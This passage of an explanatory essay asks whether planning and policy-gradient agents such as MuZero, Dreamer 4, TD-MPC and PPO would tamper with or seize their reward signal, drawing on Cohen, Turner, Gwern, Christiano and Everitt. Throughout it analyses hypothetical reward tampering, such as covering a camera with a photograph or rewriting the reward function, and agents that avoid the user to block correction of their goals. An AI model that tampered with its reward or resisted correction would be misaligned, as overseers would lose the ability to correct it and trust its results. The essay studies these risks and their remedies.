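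MuZero is a harder case because it learns to predict reward from the rewards it receives. Its reward function maps a hidden state and a move to a number. Nothing makes that number stand for the result on the board (distal) rather than the value in the computer's memory (proximal), because the two agree after every sequence of moves that MuZero can make. If a bug in the scoring program awarded a win to any player who moved a knight back and forth six times, and self-play happened to turn this up, training would teach MuZero to do it. MuZero is safe because its moves affect nothing beyond the score of the current game, not because it values chess for its own sake.

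Cohen concludes that Assumption 3 fails even for a chess player that could consider other explanations of its reward, because an explanation that includes the computer running the game is much more complicated than the game itself. If this explanation, the proximal model, needs only 1,000 more bits (about 125 typed characters) than the rules of chess, an agent with AIXI's preference for short programs would put the odds against it at about 10^301 to 1. The most a player can gain in one game is the difference between a loss and a win, so no test of the proximal model could justify even a slight risk of losing.

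A test would also be hard to carry out. Cohen imagines something like pawn moves that send a message to the people watching. AlphaZero's network covers 4,672 possible chess moves, all of which move a piece on the board, and MuZero has 18 actions in Atari games.

The horizon is also short. In board games, both programs count only the result of the current game, so control over later rewards adds nothing to their objective. In Atari games, MuZero uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 1,530 steps, or roughly 100 seconds of play, at a tolerance of one per cent.

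Commentators have nonetheless imagined a way for a chess program to affect the machine it runs on. Tree search uses a lot of memory. If the programmers forgot to limit it, a position with many branches might exhaust the computer's memory and cause the operating system to shut down other programs. The search could then use the freed memory to play better, and training might reinforce the moves that lead to such positions.

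This scenario is speculative, and a memory limit would prevent it, but it shows how training could reinforce a side effect that the planner cannot represent. The search could not plan to cause the shutdown or to defend what it had gained, because its simulated games contain no computer memory.

### Do these programs optimize reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward shapes a trained system but does not necessarily become what the system pursues. The writer Gwern Branwen has disputed this with him, citing AlphaZero as a clear counterexample.

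Gwern's main argument is that tree search converges. With enough simulations, the tree contains every way the game can end, each with its true score, so errors in the network's values stop mattering. On this view the network is only a cache, a store of approximate results that saves the search some work without changing what it calculates. Gwern also points out that tree-search programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make a win more certain, and take big risks when they are behind. This is good evidence that the programs pursue winning over material, but weaker evidence that search is the reason, since an accurate value network could produce the same style by itself.

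Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if it searches through outcomes and scores them by reward, as AIXI does. But AlphaZero's search mostly scores positions from unfinished games, using a network that may have learned to score them by something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner therefore denies that AlphaZero as a whole optimizes reward. He thinks the answer probably depends on how much explicit search on reward contributes to the program's choice of move.

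A reader commenting on the online essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* takes a position between the two, describing these programs as a component that directly maximizes reward, combined with learned heuristics that guide it.

Part of the dispute between Gwern and Turner is about words. They agree on how AlphaZero works, and its ordinary play is the same whether or not a search over learned estimates of reward is called "optimizing reward".

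Gwern's and Turner's views predict different behavior when the network's values differ from the true reward. Suppose programmers took a trained AlphaZero and reversed its scoring rule, so that being checkmated counted as a win, but did not retrain the network. Late in a game, many simulations would reach checkmate, and the new scores would steer the program toward being mated. In the opening, few if any would, so the network's old values would still determine its moves. Gwern's argument implies that more search would make the new rule take effect earlier in the game. Turner's implies that, with any practical amount of search, the program would still play much of the game by the network's old values. Both could be right, because Gwern's argument is about unlimited search and Turner's is about the programs people actually run.

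Gwern's argument fits MuZero less well. MuZero's search always uses the network's predictions, even at the end of a game, so unlimited search would converge only on the best play according to the learned model. If someone reversed the scoring rule, MuZero would keep planning for the old reward until further training corrected its predictions.

How much search helps also depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero kept improving as search time increased to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, the benefit was smaller and leveled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played them well even with a single simulation, when the network's policy alone chooses the action. By Turner's criterion, MuZero therefore comes closer to optimizing reward in Go than in Atari games. Gwern also claims that recurrent networks can learn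 to plan without any built-in search.

While training continues, MuZero fits its reward predictions to the rewards it receives, whatever their source. If some action reliably produced high reward by interfering with the reward signal, MuZero would learn to predict high reward for that action, and its search would choose it.

### What would have to change

MuZero's algorithm is not limited to games. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest it could help solve real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. They mention robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where planners that need a perfect simulator cannot be used directly.

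In such a setting, MuZero could observe and affect the cameras, computers and people that deliver its reward. Training would then strongly favor a hidden state that represents the reward process, because the hidden state is trained only to predict reward, value and policy. It could leave out a picture on the wall, but representing a person's hand on the reward button would improve its predictions.

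Even with access to the reward process, MuZero would not plan the sheet-of-paper experiment. The 2019 version has a single deterministic model, which predicts one outcome for each sequence of actions. MuZero therefore cannot represent two explanations of its reward and plan to find out which is right, so its search places no value on gaining information. The selection rule does encourage exploration, but only of branches in the simulated tree. To meet Assumption 2 in full, the planner would have to represent its uncertainty about reward and let its later actions depend on what it observed.

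Without these additions, MuZero might still discover reward tampering by accident, because it acts partly at random while gathering experience. Training could then teach it to repeat the tampering. But with an effective horizon of 100 seconds, it would gain almost nothing by preventing people from repairing the camera the next day.

Lasting control would become worthwhile only with a discount factor much closer to 1, or much longer steps. The model would also have to predict how people would respond over that time. The Atari results suggest that this is hard, since Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the limited benefit of longer search there to errors in the learned model. Agents that plan with learned models of the physical world can have the necessary sensors and motors, but they also have difficulty predicting far ahead.

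## Planners that use a learned world model and a learned reward predictor

MuZero learned to predict reward inside a game. The TD-MPC and Dreamer families of agents extend this idea to robot bodies and open-ended video games. Both learn a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and a reward predictor, which estimates the reward of a real or imagined situation. TD-MPC agents use these two components to plan before every action. Dreamer agents use them during training to practise in imagined experience, and later act using the policy they learned this way.

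### Planning before every action: TD-MPC

TD-MPC combines temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains the agent's value estimates, with model predictive control (MPC), in which the agent plans a few steps ahead, takes one action and plans again. Current members of the family build on *TD-MPC2* (2023), whose agent has five networks. An encoder compresses the observation into a latent state, similar to MuZero's hidden state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward network predicts the reward from the same inputs. A value network estimates the return from that point on, and a policy network suggests sensible actions.

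The agent learns from its own experience. As *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) describes, it stores the observations, actions and rewards of each episode and then updates its networks on random samples from this store. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a simplified version of the error that training reduces:

(r̂ − r)² + (Q̂ − y)² + ‖ẑ − z‖²

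The first term compares the predicted reward r̂ with the reward r the agent received. The second compares the value estimate Q̂ with a target y, and the third compares the predicted next latent state ẑ with the encoder's actual output z. No term requires the agent to reconstruct its camera images.

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) lists the planner's default settings. Before each action, the agent considers 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them and the rest are random variations on the previous plan. The agent runs each sequence through the dynamics network and gives it the score

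r̂(0) + γ·r̂(1) + γ²·r̂(2) + γ³·Q̂(3)

The agent then shifts its sampling toward a weighted average of the 64 best sequences and repeats the process, for six rounds in all. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan before planning again, so the agent imagines about 3,000 sequences for each action.

TD-MPC2 learned 104 simulated control tasks with a single set of training parameters. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) presents a benchmark of 200 tasks and an agent called Newt that takes instructions in ordinary language. Newt has one world model for all its tasks and bodies, and still chooses actions by the predicted return of imagined sequences, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

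### Practising in imagination: Dreamer

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions.

Training had three phases. In the first, a large neural network learned to predict the video that would follow from a series of actions. In the second, the researchers added a policy that imitated the human players and a reward predictor that estimated whether the player had just accomplished a given task. They trained the reward predictor using the game events logged in the recordings as the correct answers.

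Reinforcement learning came only in the third phase. Each imagined episode started from a recorded moment. The policy chose actions, the world model generated their consequences and the reward predictor assigned rewards. Training then made actions more likely if their imagined returns were better than expected, and less likely if they were worse. A penalty kept the policy close to the earlier version trained to imitate people. The world model stayed frozen during this phase.

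Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found diamonds. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, which Google had trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond, but most of the agent's long-range plan came from the researchers, who led it through a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of long-range planning than the length of the task suggests.

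### What the reward predictor returns for an altered channel

Suppose a robot sorts parts into a tray. A camera films the tray, a program computes a reward from the image, and a computer stores the reward in memory. The robot's planner simulates a future in which the arm holds a photograph of a full tray in front of the camera.

If the reward predictor depends only on the camera image, it will probably predict a high reward, because the photograph looks like a full tray. If it depends on a latent state that also records where the parts are, it is unclear what it will predict. This is the same choice between the distal and proximal models, except that how the network generalizes replaces the Bayesian prior.

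Tampering with the memory cell is different because no camera shows it. An imagined future with an altered cell has the same latent state as one with an unaltered cell, so the reward predictor assigns both the same reward. The planner therefore does not favor tampering, even though it would bring maximal reward.

If the arm accidentally knocks a photograph in front of the lens and a TD-MPC agent receives a reward of 1, its next updates will raise the reward it predicts for similar situations. The same would happen with MuZero.

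Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two agents that this example runs together. One forecasts the reward it will actually receive. The other predicts future states and scores them with the reward function it has now. From the present step k, they maximize the expected values of, respectively,

R(S(k+1); θ(k+1)) + R(S(k+2); θ(k+2)) + …

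R(S(k+1); θ(k)) + R(S(k+2); θ(k)) + …

Here S is the state of the world, and θ is the reward function's settings at a given time. If the agent changes θ tomorrow, the first sum changes, but the second still uses today's θ.

A TD-MPC agent belongs to the second kind at any single moment, because it scores every imagined future with its current reward network. But it keeps fitting that network to the rewards it receives, so over many updates the network learns to predict them. Dreamer 4 fits the second kind more closely, because its training in imagination uses a fixed reward predictor and collects no new rewards.

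### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a reason to tamper. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for quantities the agent maximizes, and circles for anything else that matters. Solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a quantity it maximizes. Even then, it may have no incentive, because the effect along the path might be zero.

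The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for each rock and each diamond there. The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the numbers start out reversed. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects them. Two other squares let the agent flip the numbers itself.

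With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the possible designs lead to these results once the agent has finished moving things:

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward received per step | Reward by the designers' intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present reward function and anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
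| Uses its present reward function and ignores future changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The forecasting agent tampers because changing the numbers raises its later rewards. An agent that scores the future with its present reward function gains nothing from higher numbers, but it may still have a reason to protect the ones it has. If it expects that a corrected function would later make it push rocks out of the goal area, it can avoid the user to prevent the correction. Scoring the future with the present function therefore only partly addresses the reward-seizure argument, since an agent that guards its reward function against correction has one of the motives for resisting people.

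The agent in the last row plans as if it would always follow its current function, so it has no reason to change or protect that function. The user stands on its direct route, so it crosses that square, receives the correction and from then on plans for diamonds. The good result depends partly on this layout. If the user had been in a far corner, the agent would have collected rocks, because it has no reason to seek correction either.

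The conclusion also assumes conditions that a real system might not meet. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

TD-MPC and Dreamer 4 resemble the agent in the last row because the futures they simulate don't include later versions of their own reward predictors. This is a result of using a simple planner, not a safety choice by their designers, and it could stop being true if the world model became good enough to predict the agent's own retraining.

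*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made a related proposal in 2016, to reward an agent for the futures it anticipates and penalize any plan to overwrite its reward function. The penalty must apply when the agent evaluates the plan, because the original reward function has no effect once it is replaced. The paper compares this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict.

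The penalty requires a way to recognize overwriting in an imagined future. A TD-MPC agent represents that future as a list of several hundred numbers that nobody can view as a picture. Dreamer 4 can turn its imagined futures into video, which would show an arm reaching for a camera but not a change to a file.

### Fake diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' second grid, the agent can corrupt the reward function's input but not the function itself. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds this view shows in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

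Scoring the future with the present reward function does not help here, because the function still works as its designers wrote it but receives false information. In the causal influence diagram, a path still leads from the agent's action, through the relation between the world and the observation, to the reward. Holding the sheet of paper in front of the camera is tampering of this kind, so an agent with no incentive to rewrite its reward function can still have an incentive to hold up the paper.

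One remedy is to base reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which would include the moment it stepped on the special square. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that exact policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program the agent to follow it.

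In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy: the reward function should evaluate the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still track where the real diamond is, and it has a reason to, because this helps it predict what it would see if the pictures came off. A reward function that reads this belief correctly gives no reward for the pictures.

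This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's internal state accurately and observations sometimes show whether the task is progressing. The agent must also ignore future changes to its own predictive model. Otherwise it might protect that model from retraining, for the same reason that the agent in the table's middle row avoids the user.

World-model agents already have part of this structure, because their reward predictors take a latent state as input. The remaining part requires that the rewards used to train the predictor come from someone who knows what is really in the tray. If they come from a program that examines camera images, one recorded episode with a photograph over the lens will train the predictor to assign high reward to photographs.

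The latent state must also distinguish real diamonds from fake ones. Training Dreamer 4 to predict future video encourages this somewhat, although its memory covers only 9.6 seconds. Training a TD-MPC agent encourages it less, because the agent doesn't have to predict observations.

### High predicted reward without tampering

Planners often find plans with high predicted reward but little or no actual reward. A planner selects the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can score well either because it is good or because the prediction is wrong.

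Suppose 512 plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted returns are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest predicted return will be about 0.3 too high. Averaging the best 64 plans, roughly as TD-MPC2 does, reduces the overestimate to about 0.16. Searching more plans increases it, because the planner has more errors to choose from.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, calculate how far this could go. They separate the effect of a faulty reward predictor from that of a faulty dynamics model, and show that the former can distort a policy's predicted return by at most

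ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the predictor's largest error in any situation. At Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, the bound is about 333 times ε. A predictor that is accurate almost everywhere but wrong by 1 in a single situation could therefore mislead training by up to 333, if the policy learned to stay in that situation. Actual distortions are usually much smaller. In 525 test cases, the typical gap was about a sixty-fifth of Timor and colleagues' full bound, which covers both kinds of error. They also show that random errors in reward average out over many imagined episodes, while systematic errors do not.

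*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from a general-purpose vision-language model, which predicted from images whether the task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. It had learned to produce scenes that the model misclassified as success.

Errors in the dynamics model have a similar effect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies, and it restates a similar 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about imperfect reward functions. It also derives a planning horizon within which the damage stays below a chosen tolerance. This gives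 designers a practical reason to keep horizons short, and short horizons also weaken the case for reward seizure.

None of these failures is reward seizure, because the agent has not taken control of anything it would need to defend. If the agent still receives real rewards, they will be lower than predicted, and further training will correct the error, though the planner may then find another. An agent that learns only from recorded data gets no such correction.

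As predictors improve, fewer plans will score highest because of prediction errors, so a plan that really would capture the reward signal is more likely to come out on top. Today's predictors are probably weakest on such plans. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model based on the Dreamer 4 design with 427 hours of video and found that its errors concentrated in situations that were rare in the data. For example, when shown an unfamiliar maze, the model could replace the walls with those of a maze from training. Interference with reward equipment would be rare in most recordings, so a model might predict that a covered camera's view would return to an ordinary scene.

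Training for reward can also distort the world model. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports that when researchers trained video-generating world models to score well on two general-purpose reward measures, the models produced videos that scored highly but failed the task. A planner that relied on such a model would predict success whatever it did. Dreamer 4 avoids this by freezing its world model before reinforcement learning begins.

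### Practising tampering in imagination

A model-free agent has to tamper at least once before training can reinforce tampering, but an agent that trains on futures generated by its world model does not. If the world model can generate a future in which the arm covers the lens, and the reward predictor assigns that future a high reward, this counterfactual training will make the policy more likely to cover the lens, even if the arm has never covered it.

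One source of reassurance about trained policies is that people would see clumsy early attempts at tampering and could respond. That reassurance is weaker when an agent learns inside a world model, because the early attempts might all take place there. The distinction between planners and trained policies also matters less, because a Dreamer agent compares imagined outcomes during training, and its policy can then act on the result without comparing anything.

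For this to happen, the world model would have to predict the effects of actions that the agent has never taken. Dreamer 4 shows some of this ability. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on video from Minecraft's three worlds but gave it the players' actions for only one of them. In the other two, which look very different, it still predicted the effects of actions 76 per cent as accurately as a model trained with every action, by one measure of image quality. A robot's world model might likewise learn from ordinary video what happens when someone covers a camera, and then predict the same result if the robot's arm did it.

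The reward predictor also has to assign a high reward to the tampering, although no example in its data shows this. And the tampering has to occur in the imagined episodes. Dreamer 4 starts each imagined episode from a recorded moment and uses a policy that imitates people and is penalized for departing from their behavior. If nobody in the recordings touches the camera, the policy will seldom do so in an imagined episode.

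Designers could use the same technique to protect against tampering by generating imagined episodes that contain it, having people label them with low reward, and training the policy to avoid them. This would apply the 2016 proposal to training, but it would cover only the kinds of tampering that the designers thought of and the world model could depict.

### How far current agents meet Assumptions 1 to 4

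Current world-model agents fall well short of Assumption 1, which requires an agent's hypotheses about the origin of its reward to be as good as a person's. In Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft, people could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause, and the model represents nothing about the computer that runs Minecraft. None of MuZero, Dreamer 4 and TD-MPC2 keeps rival explanations of its reward that it could test against each other.

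Both designs satisfy the part of Assumption 2 that critics find missing in many trained systems, because they select actions or policies by predicted reward. But they do not properly account for the value of information. A TD-MPC planner compares fixed sequences of three actions, so its explicit search cannot include a plan that branches on the result of an experiment. The value network could in principle compensate, but only if it had learned from earlier experience that such experiments increase reward.

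A Dreamer policy responds to what it observes in its imagined episodes, but its observations are video, and neither the policy nor the world model receives the reward as an input. A trained Dreamer 4 would therefore get no information from the sheet-of-paper experiment unless the reward also appeared on the screen.

Assumption 3, that the agent has no overwhelming bias toward the distal model, depends on the setting. In Minecraft, mouse and keyboard actions cannot separate the event in the game from its entry in the log, so the question does not arise. For a robot whose reward comes from a program that looks at images, the bias may even favor the proximal model, because a network can learn to predict such rewards more easily by imitating how the program scores images than by working out the state of the tray.

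As for Assumption 4, an agent like Dreamer 4 that learns only from recordings cannot run experiments during training. TD-MPC agents can, since they learn by acting, but both designs have short horizons. Dreamer 4 has the same discount factor as MuZero in Atari games, which gives an effective horizon of about 77 seconds at 20 actions per second. TD-MPC2 searches only three steps ahead, or a fifth of a second at the 15 frames per second of Hansen and Wang's recordings, and uses its value network to estimate the rewards after that. As with MuZero, neither agent would gain much from lasting control.

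Some current research would bring these agents closer to the argument's conditions. To fill gaps in their world model, Hansen and Wang had an agent imagine many courses of action and carry out the one for which the model seemed least reliable. After only 50 such episodes, the model adapted to new environments. This is an efficient way to collect data in a simulator, but a robot that used the same method near its own reward equipment would have a reason to interfere with that equipment simply because it had never done so before.

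Everitt and colleagues studied incentives and left it to later work to test whether practical algorithms behave accordingly. They point to REALab, a framework for studying tampering experimentally that DeepMind researchers published in 2020. The published experiments on Dreamer 4 do not include such a test. They measure success in Minecraft, the world model's accuracy, how much action data it needs and which parts of the design contribute most.

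Researchers could start with the two grids. They could train a Dreamer or TD-MPC agent on recordings in which nobody steps on the tampering squares, and count how often the agent goes to them anyway. They could then add a single recorded episode of successful tampering and count again. The first count would show whether an agent can learn to tamper from imagined experience alone, and the second would show how quickly a reward predictor starts predicting whatever reward arrives.

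## Policies trained by policy gradients

Dreamer and TD-MPC predict reward, either in training or before every action. Many other agents have no component that predicts the results of an action. They have only a policy, which is a neural network that takes in an observation and returns a probability for each available action, and a training program that adjusts those probabilities. Policy-gradient methods are a large family of such training programs. Critics of the reward-seizure argument have mainly these agents in mind, because the reward used to train the policy may play no part in how the policy chooses actions.

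### How reward enters the update

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE. Let θ be the network's weights and π(a|s) the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. An episode τ is a sequence of situations and actions that earns a total reward R(τ). Its probability is

p(τ) = p(s1) · π(a1|s1) · p(s2|s1,a1) · π(a2|s2) · …

Training should raise the expected reward J, which is the sum of p(τ)·R(τ) over all possible episodes. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Since ∇p equals p·∇log p,

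∇J = Σ R(τ) · ∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log p(τ)

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. The environment's own terms, such as p(s2|s1,a1), do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = the average over episodes of R(τ) · [∇log π(a1|s1) + ∇log π(a2|s2) + …]

The training program estimates this average by letting the policy act and recording what happens. For each recorded action it then changes the weights by

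θ ← θ + α · R · ∇log π(a|s)

where α is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The formula has no term for the environment, so the method requires neither a world model nor information about what the reward depends on. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. After the action, the training program multiplies this term by R, which determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if R is negative. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way.

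Suppose a policy keeps a score for each of three actions, makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score, and currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It takes the third action and receives a reward of 1. With a step size α of 0.1, the third score rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.08, and the other two fall by 0.05 and 0.03. The third action's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22. A reward of 2 would have changed the scores twice as much. The tutorial *Chapter 16 Policy Gradients* points out that the score of each action not taken falls in proportion to that action's probability. The update is the same whether the reward of 1 came from a full tray of parts or from a photograph of a full tray.

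Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method from 2017, makes these updates more stable. It replaces R with the advantage A, which is how much better things went than a separate value network predicted. Subtracting this prediction does not bias the update, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. This makes ∇log π average to zero over the policy's own choices, as does any constant multiple of it.

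PPO also reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far they can take the policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. At the common setting of 0.2 for ε, there is nothing more to gain from a good action once its probability has risen by a fifth, for example from 0.20 to 0.24.

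A PPO agent therefore does contain a prediction of reward, and its value network often shares layers with its policy. But the value network predicts the return from a situation, not from each possible action, and only the training program uses that prediction. An engineer could delete the value output after training without changing the agent's behavior.

### An action that training never tries

Reinforcement can act directly only on what the policy has done. Suppose some action would give a robot control of its reward, and the policy takes that action with a probability of one in a billion per step. In a hundred million steps, the expected number of times it occurs is

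10^8 × 10^(−9) = 0.1

If the policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the action at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in a hundred million steps is about 9.5 per cent. In about nine training runs out of ten, training will therefore never directly reinforce the action, however large the reward would have been. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained most of their agents for roughly a hundred million steps in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. One in a billion is not an extreme figure for anything that takes several steps, since a particular sequence of five actions, each with a probability of one per cent, has a probability of one in ten billion.

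Seizing the reward once by accident may not be enough to teach a policy to do it again. In a policy that keeps separate scores, with α at 0.1 and a reward of 1, a single success raises the action's probability by at most 22 per cent, which leaves it at about one in a billion. However, a captured reward channel might deliver much more than 1. A reward of 100 would multiply the probability by at least 22,000, and the action would then be likely to recur thousands of times in the next hundred million steps. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability by more than about a fifth per batch, whatever the reward, so it gives some protection against rare, very large rewards, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

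This arithmetic treats every action as separate, and in a neural network they are not. The same weights determine what the policy does in every situation, so reinforcing one action changes the probability of others. To a first approximation, a rewarded action a in situation s changes the log-probability of another action b in situation s′ by

α · R · ∇log π(a|s) · ∇log π(b|s′)

where the last two terms form a dot product, which is positive if the same changes to the weights make both actions more likely.

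The robot's designers might reward it for wiping dust off its camera, which takes many of the same movements as covering the lens. If each rewarded wipe raises the log-probability of covering the lens by 0.01, a thousand wipes raise it by 10, which multiplies the probability by 22,000, just as the single reward of 100 did. An action that began at one in a billion is then likely to occur about 2,200 times in the next run, and reward can then act on it directly. The dot product could also be negative, because a robot that has learned to wipe well has also learned to treat a blocked view as something to fix, and it is hard to know the sign in advance. The claim that tampering is too rare to be reinforced is therefore most reliable when the designers reward nothing that resembles tampering.

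### Turner's case against reward optimizers

Turner set out his argument in 2022 and later specified that it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, if the task is to fill a tray, a reward optimizer would choose an empty tray with reward over a full tray without it. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner does not expect training to produce such agents by default.

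Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something pleasant that any agent must want. In his example, a person presses a button that updates a robot's network whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at those moments, so the update strengthens whatever links them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but Turner sees no reason why this would lead it to press the button. Pressing would make the robot more likely to press again, but no past update has strengthened a habit of choosing actions to get the button pressed.

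Turner accepts that the outcome would differ for an agent that already acted on thoughts about reward. For example, someone who eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, and finds that it is, becomes slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. In 2022 he saw no more reason for a new policy to think about reward than about the color of the walls, but in 2025 he conceded that pretraining on text could lead it to think about reward.

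A video game experiment supports the view that training can instill a goal other than reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. The reward matched the intended task exactly, but training produced a policy that pursued something that had merely accompanied the reward. This should not reassure the designers, since the policy had not learned the intended task either.

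Cohen interprets such cases differently. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says that an agent whose experience fits two goals equally well should try the more plausible one and change its behavior according to the result. In his view, an agent that becomes certain of one of them is reasoning badly, and he expects this to limit its capability. But an agent can correct itself this way only if it still receives reward and can learn from it, which may not be true of a policy in use.

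Turner also discusses the theorems that guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms reach an optimal policy. His example is value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the optimal policy would be to go and get it. Such guarantees require the algorithm to cover every state and action, usually infinitely many times. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so nobody trains agents that way, and the theorems do not show that a real agent must discover tampering. Similarly, AIXI can fail to run the camera experiment unless its designers force it to explore. The guarantees for policy gradients are even weaker. With a neural network, one can usually expect at best a policy that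 no small change to the weights would improve.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts that limited exploration would teach an agent to care about the task instead of the reward, as Turner's argument requires. He thinks this would happen only if the two had matched perfectly in everything the agent experienced, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Another participant in the debate answered that a match in the first few examples might be enough. Those examples could leave the agent wanting the task, the reward or both. If it mostly wanted the task and could foresee how later experiences would change it, it could avoid those experiences.

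### Selection and evolution

Turner disputes the common argument that because training keeps whatever earns high reward, a long enough process should produce agents that seek reward. He argues that selecting for something does not in general produce an agent that pursues it. For example, evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always comes with it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors approaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

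Christiano agrees that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything. But he argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, should therefore come to favor policies that seek reward. He also finds the comparison with people weak, because human brains contain much besides a search for policies that earn high reward.

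The strength of this pressure depends on how the reward differs from the task. Suppose the program that scores the robot's tray counts any part on the rim twice. A policy that sought reward would put parts on the rim, but so would a policy with a simple habit of putting them there, and training can strengthen that habit as soon as a few parts land on the rim by chance. A single flaw therefore creates little pressure toward anything more general. If a hundred tasks each had a different flaw, the policy would need a hundred habits to exploit them, whereas one disposition to work out what earns reward would cover them all and would also apply to new flaws.

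Turner also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking on every task but each specialized habit only on its own task. He notes, however, that selection favors doing the rewarded activities just as much as reward-directed thinking. The variety of training tasks may therefore matter more than the amount of training.

Cohen does not think evolution is a good guide. In the interview, he says that people do fairly well at spreading their genes, and that evolution is a slow and rather stupid optimizer that is still acting on us. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for human behavior to have evolved in response to them. He expects future reinforcement learning algorithms to be far quicker to discard policies that earn less reward.

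He also argues that evolution can test a trait only in real lives, while an algorithm with a world model can test a policy in imagined situations, such as a world with sperm banks, before they arise. This is a good reply for Dreamer and similar agents, but ordinary policy-gradient training has no world model, so it resembles evolution in this respect. Fast updates also do not help a policy learn a behavior that never occurs and that no rewarded behavior makes more likely.

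Turner also appeals to what people learn within a lifetime, since most people do not devote themselves to stimulating their brains' reward circuits. Cohen replied that people are not pure reinforcement learners, since sexual attraction, for example, appears before any experience that could have rewarded it. If inborn drives like this explain why people don't pursue reward above everything else, people provide little evidence about networks that lack such drives. A defender of Turner objected that Turner's account does include inborn reward circuits. This dispute is about neuroscience, and neither side's view of the brain establishes what a policy gradient will do to an artificial network.

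### Control of the button without a desire for reward

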